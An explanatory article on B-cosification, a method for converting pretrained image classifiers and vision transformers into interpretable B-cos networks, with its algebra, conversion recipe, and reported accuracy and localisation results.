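# B-cosification: converting pretrained neural networks into interpretable B-cos models

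## What is a B-cos network, and why convert an existing model into one?

B-cosification is a method for turning a trained neural network into a B-cos network, a type of model whose output for any given input equals a single matrix multiplied by that input. Displaying the matrix as a picture shows which parts of an image counted towards its classification. Shreyash Arya, Sukrut Rao, Moritz Böhle and Bernt Schiele developed the method at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. Their 2024 NeurIPS paper, *B-cosification*, covers image classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

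### Explanations after the fact

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. That score depends on millions of weights, and reading them individually doesn't explain why the network classified a photograph as "goldfinch". Most attempts to explain a classification run a separate procedure on the trained network, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation. GradCAM, a popular post-hoc method, uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer and produces a coarse heatmap. Other methods cover parts of the image and record how the score changes.

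A faithful explanation reflects what the model computed, whether or not a person finds it plausible. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Böhle (2024) judges an explanation by how faithful it is and how easily a human can understand it. A heatmap can be easy to understand but unfaithful. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) tested attribution methods for faithfulness in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They placed several images in a grid and gave each its own classification head, wired so that no other image could affect its score. Any importance that a method assigns to a neighbouring image is therefore an error, and some widely used methods made that error. Böhle also describes an earlier check by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who scrambled the parameters of trained networks and found that some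 methods still produced much the same heatmaps.

### The linear map inside a ReLU network

Conventional networks already contain something close to an exact explanation. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, the bias term, to every output. Between layers sits a non-linear function, most often ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For one particular input every ReLU is either open or shut, and with those states fixed nothing non-linear remains. Take a network of two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, and let D(x) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each open ReLU and a 0 for each shut one. Then

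y = W₂D(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂D(x)W₁x + W₂D(x)b₁ + b₂.

The matrix in front of x is W(x) = W₂D(x)W₁, and the remaining terms make up b(x), so y = W(x)x + b(x). A different input may activate different ReLUs and so get a different matrix, which is why Böhle and his co-authors call such models dynamic linear. W(x) equals the gradient of the output with respect to the input, so it takes little computation to obtain. Multiplying it elementwise with the input gives a contribution map, written W(x)x, which shows how much each pixel added to the score.

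However, the map leaves out b(x). For example, a unit that computes ReLU(2x − 3) returns 1 at x = 2. Its gradient there is 2, so the contribution map credits the input with 2 × 2 = 4 and omits the −3. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that the output of a ReLU network without biases exactly equals its gradient times its input, and that a network with biases needs further terms for them. These terms come from every layer. Arya and colleagues point out that merging them into one picture requires choosing a rule, and that every rule has trade-offs.

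Biases are only part of the problem, because W(x) itself usually looks like noise. Ordinary training does nothing to make its rows resemble anything in the image. In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) attribute the noise to the highly non-linear way in which a ReLU network's matrix depends on the input. Depth may also contribute. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) shows that gradients in deep ReLU networks increasingly resemble white noise as layers are added, and that skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer, greatly reduce the effect. That analysis applies to networks before training, so it can explain only some of the noise in a trained classifier. According to Arya and colleagues, removing the biases from a ReLU network often leaves its matrices unreadable and can considerably reduce accuracy.

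### The B-cos transformation

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the unit from which networks are built. An ordinary linear unit computes the dot product wᵀx, which equals the length of the weight vector times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The B-cos transformation first rescales the weight vector to length one, written ŵ, and then multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine:

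B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

B is a number that the designer picks before training. With B = 1 the extra factor disappears and a linear unit remains.

Let the weight be (1, 0) and B = 2. The input (3, 4) has length 5, and its cosine with the weight is 3/5, or 0.6. For this input, a linear unit returns 3 and the B-cos unit returns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The input (5, 0) also has length 5 but points along the weight, so its cosine is 1 and both units return 5. Misalignment therefore reduces the linear unit's output by 40% and the B-cos unit's by 64%. At B = 3, the B-cos output for (3, 4) would drop to 1.08.

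Suppose that training favors a large output on (3, 4). A conventional unit can produce one by lengthening its weight to (2, 0), which gives 6 without changing the weight's direction. A B-cos unit's weight always has length one, so its output can never exceed the length of the input, which is 5. It reaches 5 only by turning its weight to (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the input. With B = 2 this turn raises the output from 1.8 to 5, whereas with B = 1 it would raise it from 3 to 5, so a higher B strengthens the incentive to align, which is called alignment pressure.

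The training loss pushes the network toward large outputs. Böhle and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and falls as the logit of the correct class rises. Since every layer's output is bounded, the network reaches its maximum output only when the units in all its layers line up with their inputs. A toy problem in the same paper shows the effect on a single unit that separates a cluster of red points from another class. When the other class moved, the best weight changed direction with B = 1 but still pointed at the red cluster with a high B, so the weight came to depict that class itself.

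The cosine factor can also move over to the weights. In the example, 1.8 is the dot product of (0.6, 0) and (3, 4), where (0.6, 0) is the original weight scaled by the cosine. A whole B-cos layer therefore multiplies its input by a matrix whose rows have each undergone such a scaling. B-cos layers carry no bias terms, so no constants get in the way when one layer feeds the next, and the matrices multiply into one:

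y = W̃_L(a_L) ⋯ W̃₂(a₂) W̃₁(x) x = W(x)x,

where a₂ to a_L are the inputs to the later layers. This W(x) is the dynamic linear summary of the network, and the contributions it yields add up to the logit with nothing left over.

The summary is exact in that it accounts fully for the score the model gave, but it does not predict how the score would change with the input. In the example, the contribution map for (3, 4) is (1.8, 0), which assigns nothing to the second feature. Yet deleting that feature leaves (3, 0), which points along the weight, and the output rises from 1.8 to 3. The second feature had lowered the output by reducing the input's alignment with the weight, but the map includes this effect in the scaling of the first feature.

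### Measuring whether the map points at the right thing

The summary is complete as a matter of algebra, but it may still highlight the wrong part of an image, so the B-cos papers test localisation with the grid pointing game, or GridPG. The experimenter chooses images of different classes that the model classifies confidently on their own, tiles them into an n × n grid, and computes an explanation for each class in turn. The localisation score is the positive contribution inside the correct cell divided by the positive contribution in the whole grid. A perfect map scores 100%, and one that spreads its contributions evenly scores 1/n². *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) therefore puts chance at 25% for 2×2 grids and 11% for 3×3 grids.

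Arya and colleagues use 3×3 grids for convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, and 2×2 grids for vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch influence every other. Their scores for the two families are therefore not directly comparable. The grid sizes follow Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*. Tiled images differ from the training images much more for a transformer than for a convolutional network, so they slid the transformer across the grid in overlapping windows. They used the smaller grid because this required extra computation.

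An older kind of test checks whether a heatmap falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Böhle objects that this makes human expectation the standard, so an explanation that correctly showed a model's reliance on the background would lose points. GridPG avoids this problem by counting the whole cell, background included, but it can still penalize a faithful explanation. Rao and colleagues demonstrate this with a grid containing two breeds of dog. Features of one dog affected the logit for the other, and a map that faithfully showed this would have scored worse. A high GridPG score is therefore good evidence that a map separates the classes, but only indirect evidence that it is faithful. For B-cos networks, the case for faithfulness rests on the algebra.

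### From CoDA to B-cos

B-cos networks were Böhle's second design of this kind. The first, which he published with Schiele and Mario Fritz in 2021, was the Convolutional Dynamic Alignment (CoDA) network. Each of its units computes a new weight vector from each input and caps the vector's length, so, as in a B-cos network, the output can reach its maximum only when the weights align with the input. CoDA networks matched conventional networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImagenet, two benchmarks of small images. For ImageNet, the usual large benchmark for image classification, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Optimising for Interpretability*, joined CoDA layers to a conventional network, but the hybrid could be explained well only from its intermediate layers onward.

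The B-cos transformation keeps the two principles, dynamic linearity and alignment, in a form simple enough to use in existing architectures. The networks in the 2022 paper still omitted ReLU and the normalisation layers that stabilise training. The 2024 journal version restored normalisation without its additive constants and extended the approach to a wide range of standard convolutional networks and to vision transformers. Attention, the operation with which transformers mix information between patches, was already dynamically linear, since it multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. Vision transformers also add a learnt position code to each patch, which acts much like a bias. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that a summary in terms of the image alone is therefore incomplete, though they saw no harm to interpretability in their experiments. Their strongest models exceeded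 80% accuracy on ImageNet. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 to strengthen alignment improved localisation but reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

In a 2022 interview with Computer Vision News, Böhle argued for building interpretability into the model. As the magazine reports his view, the difficulty with post-hoc explanations is that nobody knows which features a network used, so nobody can tell whether to trust the explanation. He granted that a post-hoc method that worked on every network would be attractive, because it would leave their accuracy unchanged. He attributed the interest in his work to the usual trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which he said good design could avoid.

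Böhle's thesis also argues that a single setting, such as B or the loss function, can change what a network learns during training and how readable its summary is. Post-hoc methods ignore such details by definition, so an approximation that suits one network may fail on another. This is a reason to check post-hoc explanations for each model, thoughBöhle accepts that many of them may still be sound. In his own earlier study, a post-hoc method applied to an Alzheimer's classifier highlighted brain regions that the disease is known to affect. He also acknowledges that he had not tested the usefulness of B-cos explanations on human participants, so the claim that people can understand them rests on how the pictures look and how well they localise.

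### The cost of starting over

Böhle defended the thesis in May 2024. Its closing list of open problems includes the suggestion that conventional models might be "B-cosified" by fine-tuning them with a higher B. *B-cosification* carried out that suggestion. Böhle did the work at the Max Planck Institute and had moved to Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, by the time it was in print.

B-cos networks were expensive to train because each one had to be trained from scratch. They could use an existing model's architecture but not its learnt weights. For an ImageNet classifier, training from scratch usually meant 90 passes through the training images. Much current work builds on foundation models, which are large networks that one organisation trains and many others adapt. Arya and colleagues say that training a model of that size from scratch can cost millions of dollars.

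## How is a pretrained network turned into a B-cos network?

A conventional network is already a limited kind of B-cos network, with B = 1 and bias terms. Starting from this observation, Arya and colleagues list six differences between conventional models and B-cos models trained from scratch, and decide which setting the converted network should use for each.

| Property | Conventional | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
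|---|---|---|---|
| Input channels | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Normalised inputs | yes | no | yes |
| Weights of length one | no | yes | no |
| Activation function | ReLU | none | ReLU |
| Bias terms | yes | no | no |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In their conference slides, Arya and colleagues separate the changes that preserve the network's function from those that alter it. Adding input channels leaves the scores for every image unchanged. Removing the biases and raising B alter the function, so the network then needs fine-tuning to recover its accuracy. The converted network keeps the conventional settings for input normalisation, weight length and activation function because the pretrained weights were learned with those settings.

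### Six colour channels

A conventional network receives three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 1 before normalisation. B-cos networks receive six: [r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b]. Böhle and colleagues give two reasons for the extra channels. First, with three channels a black pixel is (0, 0, 0) and contributes nothing whatever its weights are, so a network trained to produce large outputs would favour bright regions. Second, six channels allow the rows of W(x) to be turned back into colours, because each colour has its own direction. Alignment pressure shapes the direction of a weight vector but not its length, and with three channels an almost black pixel, (0.001, 0, 0), points in the same direction as a bright red one, (1, 0, 0).

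The first layer of a pretrained network has weights for only three channels. It also expects normalised values, s′ = (s − μ)/σ, where μ is the channel's mean over the training images and σ its standard deviation. An inverted channel has mean 1 − μ and the same standard deviation, so its normalised value is

(1 − s − (1 − μ))/σ = −(s − μ)/σ = −s′.

The inverted channels therefore carry the same numbers with the opposite sign. Arya and colleagues halve each first-layer weight w and give the inverted channel the negative half. The two halves add up to the old result:

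(w/2)s′ + (−w/2)(−s′) = ws′.

Suppose a channel has the value 0.6, with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.25. Its normalised value is 0.8, and multiplying by a weight of 0.5 gives 0.4. In the six-channel version, the original channel contributes 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and the inverted one contributes (−0.25) × (−0.8) = 0.2, so the total is again 0.4.

Keeping the normalisation means that the x in W(x)x is the normalised image, in which a pixel of exactly average colour consists of six zeros. Such a pixel can't contribute to any score, just as a black pixel couldn't in the plain three-channel encoding.

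### Activations and the length of the weights

B-cos networks can do without an activation function because the cosine factor is itself non-linear. They also tolerate some activation functions. Böhle and colleagues had tested MaxOut, in which each unit computes two weighted sums and passes on the larger. For any one input, the unit applies whichever weight vector won, so the network stays dynamically linear. A ReLU unit is a MaxOut unit whose second weight vector contains only zeros:

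max(vᵀx, 0ᵀx) = ReLU(vᵀx).

Arya and colleagues therefore leave ReLU where it is.

The original B-cos design relies on weights of length one for its alignment pressure. Pretrained weights have different lengths, and rescaling them would disturb the network. In most convolutional networks, they don't need to be rescaled, because a BatchNorm layer follows each convolution. BatchNorm subtracts the mean of a unit's outputs and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by a learnt factor γ and adds a learnt constant β. If a weight vector doubles in length, the unit's outputs double, and so do their mean and standard deviation. The factor of two cancels, so longer weights don't increase the unit's output after BatchNorm.

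Since the later B-cos networks also include normalisation layers, Arya and colleagues conclude that unit-length weights can't be what makes the networks' explanations good. This argument fails where a linear layer isn't followed by a normalisation layer. In a vision transformer, a linear layer often feeds an activation function or a skip connection instead. For these cases, Arya and colleagues rely on experiments, and report consistently good results with unnormalised weights across all their models.

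### Attention and GELU

Vision transformers contain two further operations that have to fit into the summary. Their activation function is usually GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

GELU(x) = x × (0.5 + 0.5 erf(x/√2)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. Arya and colleagues read the bracket as a weight that depends on the input. At x = 1 the bracket equals about 0.84, so the unit multiplies its input by 0.84.

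In a ReLU network without biases, W(x) equals the ordinary gradient. The gradient of GELU, however, also includes how the bracket changes with x, which makes it about 1.08 at x = 1. A contribution map built from that gradient would assign the input a contribution of 1.08, although the unit outputs only 0.84. To get the exact W(x), a program has to hold the bracket constant while it computes the gradient. The cosine factor in a B-cos layer must be held constant too.

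Attention is already dynamically linear, so it only needs its mixing proportions held constant in the same way. It computes A(X)VX, where X holds the representations of the image patches, V is a fixed weight matrix and A(X) contains the mixing proportions. When Böhle and colleagues built B-cos transformers from scratch, they got the best results by keeping the computation of A(X) and V linear, with B = 1. They used the B-cos transformation only for the projection that combines the outputs of the attention heads. They suspect that linear layers work better with the softmax inside attention.

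After these steps the network still computes the same function as before. Its W(x) can now be drawn in colour, but the pictures are hard to read because the weights haven't been trained to align with the inputs.

### Raising B and removing the biases

Setting B to 2 multiplies every unit's output by a cosine, which weakens some outputs much more than others. Removing the biases also shifts the outputs. The later layers then receive inputs that their weights were not trained on, so the network needs fine-tuning to correct for these changes.

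Arya and colleagues compared several ways of making the two changes on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned each version for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. For B, they either set it to its final value at the start, raised it linearly from 1 to 2 over part or all of the training, or let the network learn it. For the biases, they either deleted them at the start or applied weight decay, a penalty that pulls them towards zero. The localisation scores come from GridPG with 3×3 grids, where chance is 11%.

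| ResNet-18 version | Accuracy (%) | Localisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, pretrained | 69.6 | 21.4 |
| B-cos, trained from scratch | 68.5 | 87.4 |
| B = 2 at once, biases deleted | 71.5 | 87.6 |
| B raised over 5 epochs | 71.6 | 88.1 |
| B raised over 45 epochs | 71.1 | 88.8 |
| B raised over 90 epochs | 70.2 | 88.8 |
| B learnt | 71.8 | 89.4 |
| B = 2, biases kept | 71.2 | 47.2 |
| Bias decay 0.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |
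| Bias decay 0.5 | 71.4 | 90.2 |
| Bias decay 0.9 | 71.6 | 91.2 |

B-cosification uses the simplest version of the conversion, which sets B to 2 and deletes the biases before fine-tuning begins. Learning B gave a localisation score 1.8 points higher, and the strongest bias decay gave one 3.6 points higher, while the spread between repeated runs of these versions was at most 0.2 points. The reasons for choosing the simple version are mostly practical. A learnt B adds parameters to optimise, and bias decay adds a setting that trades accuracy against how close the biases get to zero. Setting B to 2 at the start also means fine-tuning can stop as soon as the results are good enough, whereas a gradual schedule has to finish before B reaches 2. The slowest schedule had the lowest accuracy of all the converted versions, perhaps because it left the network almost no time to train with B at 2.

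Deleting the biases also guarantees a complete contribution map, an advantage that the scores don't measure. Decay only pushes the biases towards zero, and the map leaves out whatever remains of them.

Most of the gain in localisation came from raising B from 1 to 1.5. With B fixed at 1, the localisation score was 33.9%, compared with 84.3% at 1.5 and 87.6% at 2. Accuracy hardly changed, averaging 70.6% at B = 1, 71.6% at 1.5 and 71.5% at 2 over several runs. By contrast, a higher B had somewhat reduced accuracy in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment with networks trained from scratch.

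The best value may depend on the kind of model. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) chose 1.5 for language models. On a hate speech dataset, they found that accuracy declined above 1.25 and explanations became less faithful above about 1.5. They attribute the loss of faithfulness to maps in which too few words have a contribution clearly different from zero.

On ResNet-18, the effects of raising B and removing the biases depend heavily on each other. Making both changes gave 87.6% localisation, while raising B but keeping the biases gave 47.2%. The runs at B = 1 reached only about 34%. They appear to have had no biases, since the B = 2 result in the same comparison is identical to the bias-free result.

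### The bias hidden in BatchNorm

Biases can contribute a large part of a score, and the map leaves that part out. In networks for CIFAR-10, Böhle and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two highest-scoring classes came from bias terms. The biases accounted for most of the gap on many images when the networks used BatchNorm, but did not seem to be decisive with LayerNorm, which normalises each image separately.

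Deleting the constants labelled as biases, such as BatchNorm's β, isn't enough to prevent this, because the mean that BatchNorm subtracts can also act as a bias. During training, that mean comes from the current batch of images. At inference, the layer subtracts a stored average, which is the same for every image. Suppose a unit outputs 5, the stored mean is 3, the standard deviation is 2 and γ is 1. The layer returns (5 − 3)/2 = 1. Its linear part multiplies the input by 1/2, so a contribution map credits the input with 2.5 and omits the remaining −1.5. Without the subtraction, the layer returns 2.5 and the map accounts for all of it.

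B-cos networks therefore use a BatchNorm that only rescales. LayerNorm doesn't have this problem because it computes its mean from the current image. Subtracting that mean is a linear operation on the input, so the summary can include it.

A network can also learn a substitute for the biases it has lost. Böhle and colleagues found that some of their bias-free models drew positive contributions for every class from the edges of the image, which are always present, and then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps showed this correctly but were hard to read. The researchers fixed this by changing the training target for each wrong class from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so the network no longer needed strong evidence against every wrong class.

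### Where to pool

Many image classifiers end by averaging their features over all positions in the image (global average pooling) and then applying a linear layer that computes the class scores. The order of these two steps starts to matter when the linear layer is replaced with a B-cos layer.

In an example with B = 2 and a class weight of (1, 0), two positions have features (4, 3) and (3, 4), so their cosines with the weight are 0.8 and 0.6. If the B-cos layer comes before pooling, the positions contribute 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 before averaging, and the better-aligned position accounts for 64% of the total. If pooling comes first, the layer receives only the average, (3.5, 3.5), and scales both contributions by the same cosine. They keep their original ratio of 4 to 3, and the better-aligned position accounts for 57%. Classifying first scales each position's contribution by its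 own alignment with the class weight, which should help to keep a class's contributions away from the wrong parts of the image.

Böhle and colleagues had already placed the classifier before global average pooling in their networks, to make them easier to evaluate on image grids. The conversion code by Arya and colleagues appears to do the same for vision transformers, since its names for those experiments include "gapReorder", where "gap" presumably stands for global average pooling. Swapping the order during conversion doesn't change the network's output, because the two versions are equivalent until B rises above 1.

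### The constant that remains

One bias remains after the conversion, the logit bias, which is a fixed constant that B-cos classifiers add to every class score before a sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. Böhle and colleagues set it to log(1/(C − 1)), where C is the number of classes. An input that provides no evidence then gets a probability of 1/C for each class, and the network has to detect positive evidence for the correct one. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the constant is about −6.9.

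So the summary is not quite complete. The contributions add up exactly to the logit before the constant is added, but the sigmoid receives W(x)x − 6.9. A class needs contributions totalling more than 6.9 to reach a probability above one half, and the map doesn't show that threshold. Leaving the constant out is harmless for most purposes, because it is the same for every class and image. It can't change which class scores highest or explain why two images got different scores. The effect of biases inside the layers, however, varies with the input.

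### The recipe

The procedure that Arya and colleagues applied to their image classifiers comes down to six steps:

1. Take a pretrained network and widen its first layer to six input channels. Halve the existing weights, give the inverted channels the negative halves, and keep the input normalisation.
2. Keep the remaining weights at their original lengths, and keep ReLU or GELU.
3. Replace the linear and convolutional layers with B-cos layers and set B to 2. Attention already fits the summary.
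4. Delete the bias terms, including the learnt constants in normalisation layers and the mean that BatchNorm subtracts. Keep the fixed logit bias.
5. Place the final classifier before global average pooling.
6. Fine-tune the network on its original task for up to 90 epochs. For ResNet-18 the authors used AdamW, a standard optimiser, with a cosine schedule that gradually lowers the learning rate. In the code that Arya and colleagues released, the names of the vision transformer experiments include the value 0.001, apparently the learning rate. Only the base and large transformers use a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises. CLIP needs a different training loss.

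## Do converted image classifiers stay accurate, and do their explanations improve?

In 2024, Arya and colleagues tested B-cosification on twelve ImageNet models, a mix of convolutional networks and vision transformers of several sizes. Ten of the converted networks were more accurate than the corresponding B-cos networks trained from scratch, and the average gain across all twelve was 2.5 percentage points. Five of the twelve were also more accurate than the original pretrained models.

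The comparison with the original networks makes conversion look better than it is, because fine-tuning gave the converted networks up to 90 more epochs of training than the originals. When Arya and colleagues trained the originals for another 90 epochs, the originals were more accurate than the converted networks in ten of twelve cases.

| Compared with | Result over the twelve models |
|---|---|
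| B-cos trained from scratch | Converted ahead in 10, by 2.5 points on average over all 12 |
| Pretrained original | Converted ahead in 5 |
| Original with 90 more epochs | Original ahead in 10 |
| B-cos trained equally long | Converted no longer ahead for the largest transformers |

Converted networks are usually less accurate than conventional networks given the same training, and the gap can be considerable. ResNet-50 v2 fell from 80.9% to 77.3% accuracy, so it misclassified nearly a fifth more images.

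The comparison with B-cos models trained from scratch is also uneven, because a converted network has been trained twice, first conventionally and then in B-cos form, while a from-scratch model has been trained only once. For the largest transformers, the extra training seems to account for the converted networks' entire advantage (last row of the table).

### What the speedup counts

Arya and colleagues report an average training speedup of 5.2. The speedup is the number of epochs used to train a B-cos model from scratch divided by the number of fine-tuning epochs the converted model needs to match its accuracy. For example, if the from-scratch model took 90 epochs and the converted model matches its accuracy after 18, the speedup is 5.

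The average covers only the ten models that caught up, since the ratio doesn't exist for the other two. Because it is an average of ratios, it also gives a lot of weight to the quickest conversions. If one network catches up after 9 epochs and another after 45, their speedups are 10 and 2, which average 6. Together, though, they need 54 epochs instead of 180, a combined speedup of 3.3.

This calculation leaves out pretraining, which is reasonable for someone who downloads an existing model. Someone who has to train the model first should count those epochs too. Training a conventional network for 90 epochs and then converting it in 18 takes 108 epochs in total, more than the 90 needed to train a B-cos network directly.

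There is some trade-off between the speedup and the accuracy gain. The speedup is measured at the point where the converted network matches the accuracy of the one trained from scratch. Getting the full accuracy gain requires more training, and a conversion that runs for all 90 epochs takes as many as training from scratch usually does.

### Starting weights and weight length

ResNet-50 v1 and v2 have the same architecture but different pretrained weights. The v2 weights come from a longer and more elaborate training recipe, and 90 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning might not preserve all of its gains. This may be why v2 lost so much accuracy in conversion.

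*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) lists an accuracy of 76.1% for a standard pretrained ResNet-50 and 75.9% for a B-cos ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Despite its drop from the original, the converted v2 network is still more accurate than both, at 77.3%. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to which model to convert, because a strong model can lose several points and still be more accurate than the alternatives.

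Arya and colleagues examined this dependence by converting ResNet-50 from five starting points: random weights, the v1 and v2 weights, and weights from DINO and CLIP. DINO is a method for training image models without labels. The random start is a control, because it has the converted architecture but nothing learnt in pretraining. The choice of starting weights affected the result.

The recipe may also make transformers less accurate than they could be, because it keeps the pretrained weights at their original lengths. This choice has less theoretical support in transformers than in convolutional networks. In an appendix, Arya and colleagues tried weights of length one instead. Five of six transformers improved, and ViTc-B, a base-sized transformer with convolutional layers at its front, no longer trailed its counterpart trained from scratch. Unnormalised weights are simpler to convert,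 but these results are a reason to try both versions on a transformer.

### Localisation

The explanations improved much more clearly than the accuracy. On GridPG, the converted networks scored 32.7 to 71.0 points higher than the standard models, and about as high as B-cos networks trained from scratch. The gains may vary partly because the chance score is higher on the smaller grids used for transformers.

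Any gain over a standard network's explanation depends on which explanation of that network is used for comparison. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found that it also depends on how the network's last layer was trained. They froze pretrained networks, trained only a new classification layer on top, called a probe, and compared two loss functions for that layer.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, applies a softmax to turn the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all logits by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same, but the explanation can change completely.

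Two classifiers can return the same probabilities but give different explanations. For example, if two features have values 2 and 1, and classes A and B have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the logits are 2 and 1, and A's whole score comes from the first feature. Adding (0, 3) to both weight vectors changes the logits to 5 and 4. The difference is still 1, so the softmax returns the same probabilities, but the second feature now contributes 3 of A's score of 5, or 60%. Gairola and colleagues constructed two such equivalent probes for a real network, with localisation scores of 65.7% and 11.9%.

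Binary cross-entropy, the loss used for B-cos classifiers, removes this freedom because it scores each class separately. Raising the logit of a wrong class from 1 to 4 raises that class's probability from 0.73 to 0.98 and increases the loss. Training therefore discourages the network from basing its scores on evidence that all classes share.

The effect on a ResNet-50 trained with labels was very large. The table gives localisation scores in percent for probes trained with each loss. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's output score backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each layer.

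| Network and explanation | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos, own contribution map | 15 | 87 |
| B-cos, Integrated Gradients | 24 | 86 |
| B-cos, GradCAM | 14 | 72 |
| B-cos, input × gradient | 15 | 65 |
| Conventional, GradCAM | 16 | 42 |
| Conventional, LRP | 9 | 32 |
| Conventional, Integrated Gradients | 14 | 28 |
| Conventional, input × gradient | 10 | 18 |

Accuracy barely moved in the conventional network, from 75.5% to 75.6%, and rose from 72.4% to 73.7% in the B-cos one.

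Converted classifiers are fine-tuned with binary cross-entropy, whereas standard classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, so the gains reported for conversion combine the effects of the architecture and the loss. The loss alone can't produce the gains, at least when only the last layer is retrained, because the conventional network's best explanation reached 42% with binary cross-entropy, less than half the score of the B-cos map. The architecture alone can't produce them either, because the B-cos network's own map scored 15% when its last layer was trained with cross-entropy.

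In the B-cos rows, the network's own map scored 22 points higher than the ordinary gradient with binary cross-entropy, because the map holds the cosine factor constant and the gradient does not. Integrated Gradients scored within a point of the map, so a B-cos network also makes some post-hoc methods work better.

### Getting there without conversion

For networks pretrained without labels, changing the loss was sometimes enough to make a conventional network's explanations localise about as well as a B-cos network's, or better. When Gairola and colleagues switched to binary cross-entropy, the localisation score of LRP, a post-hoc method, rose from 52% to 92% on a conventional DINO network. The score of the contribution map rose from 43% to 80% on a B-cos DINO network. The two methods scored closer together with other label-free training. LRP scored 80% and the B-cos map 81% with MoCov2,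 and they scored 66% and 71% with BYOL.

For a heatmap that only needs to separate classes, retraining the last layer is therefore worth trying before converting the whole network. It takes much less compute because that layer holds less than a tenth of the parameters, but the outcome is hard to predict. LRP reached 92% on DINO but only 32% on the network trained with labels, and GradCAM and input × gradient showed no consistent improvement across conventional networks. Retraining the last layer also leaves bias terms in the rest of the network, so it does not provide the exact explanations that motivate B-cos networks.

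A compromise is to put a small B-cos network on top of a frozen conventional one. Gairola and colleagues replaced the single layer with three B-cos layers, which made up about 10% of the model's parameters. With DINO, this raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and the localisation score of Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89%. With MoCov2, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 71.3% and localisation from 69% to 83%. Three conventional layers also improved accuracy, but on ImageNet they tended to make localisation worse. The alignment pressure in the B-cos layers plausibly explains the difference, since it favours class-specific features over background shared by many classes.

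In such a hybrid, only the top layers have an exact linear summary. To trace a classification back to pixels, the user still needs a post-hoc method for the frozen part.

### How much a grid score is worth

All the localisation results above come from artificial grids of photographs. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) point out in *FunnyBirds* that such grids can fall outside the domain a network was trained on. The network may therefore behave differently on a grid than on a single photograph. The grids also include only images that the network already classifies confidently, although explanations are arguably most needed when a network is unsure or wrong.

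Smoothing a noisy attribution map can also change its GridPG score, because positive and negative contributions from neighbouring pixels cancel and GridPG counts only what remains positive. In 2022, Böhle and colleagues smoothed the attribution maps before scoring them.

Large differences on grids can also shrink on ordinary photographs. Gairola and colleagues explained a conventional vision transformer with a method that traces importance through its attention layers. Changing the loss raised this method's grid score from 34% to 50%. On individual ImageNet images, the share of positive contribution that fell inside boxes drawn around the objects rose only from 71.0% to 72.1%. For objects whose boxes covered less than a quarter of the image, it rose from 26.4% to 28.2%. Box scores are imperfect too, but these much smaller gains suggest that a grid score is not a general measure of explanation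 quality.

### Deleting parts of the image

A more direct way to test an explanation is to remove part of the image and measure how the class score changes. If a map gives a patch a large contribution, removing that patch should lower the score sharply. Hesse and colleagues built such a test for ImageNet. They divided each image into 16 patches, blanked out one patch at a time, and ranked the patches by how far the logit of the correct class dropped. They then ranked the patches by their attribution and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

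Networks don't normally see blank patches in training, so a drop after removing a patch might come from the unusual input instead of the lost information. To prevent this, the researchers first fine-tuned every model for 30 epochs on images, half of which had a random patch missing. This barely changed the accuracy of the standard and B-cos ResNet-50 models.

A B-cos ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 0.314. On a conventional ResNet-50, the best post-hoc method, a version of Integrated Gradients, scored 0.255, while GradCAM scored 0.236 and input × gradient scored 0.07. The B-cos map beat these methods by much less than on GridPG, and it scored far below BagNet-33. BagNet classifies small patches of an image separately and combines the results, which makes it less accurate but much easier to explain.

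| Model | Best deletion score | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without the most damaging patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional ResNet-50 | 0.255 | 76.9 | 54.0 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.314 | 75.8 | 38.3 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.797 | 68.4 | 55.2 |

The modest B-cos score is consistent with the algebra, because a contribution map explains the model's original output but does not show how a deletion would change it. In BagNet, most patches keep their contributions when another patch is deleted, so the same map can also be used to predict the effect of a deletion.

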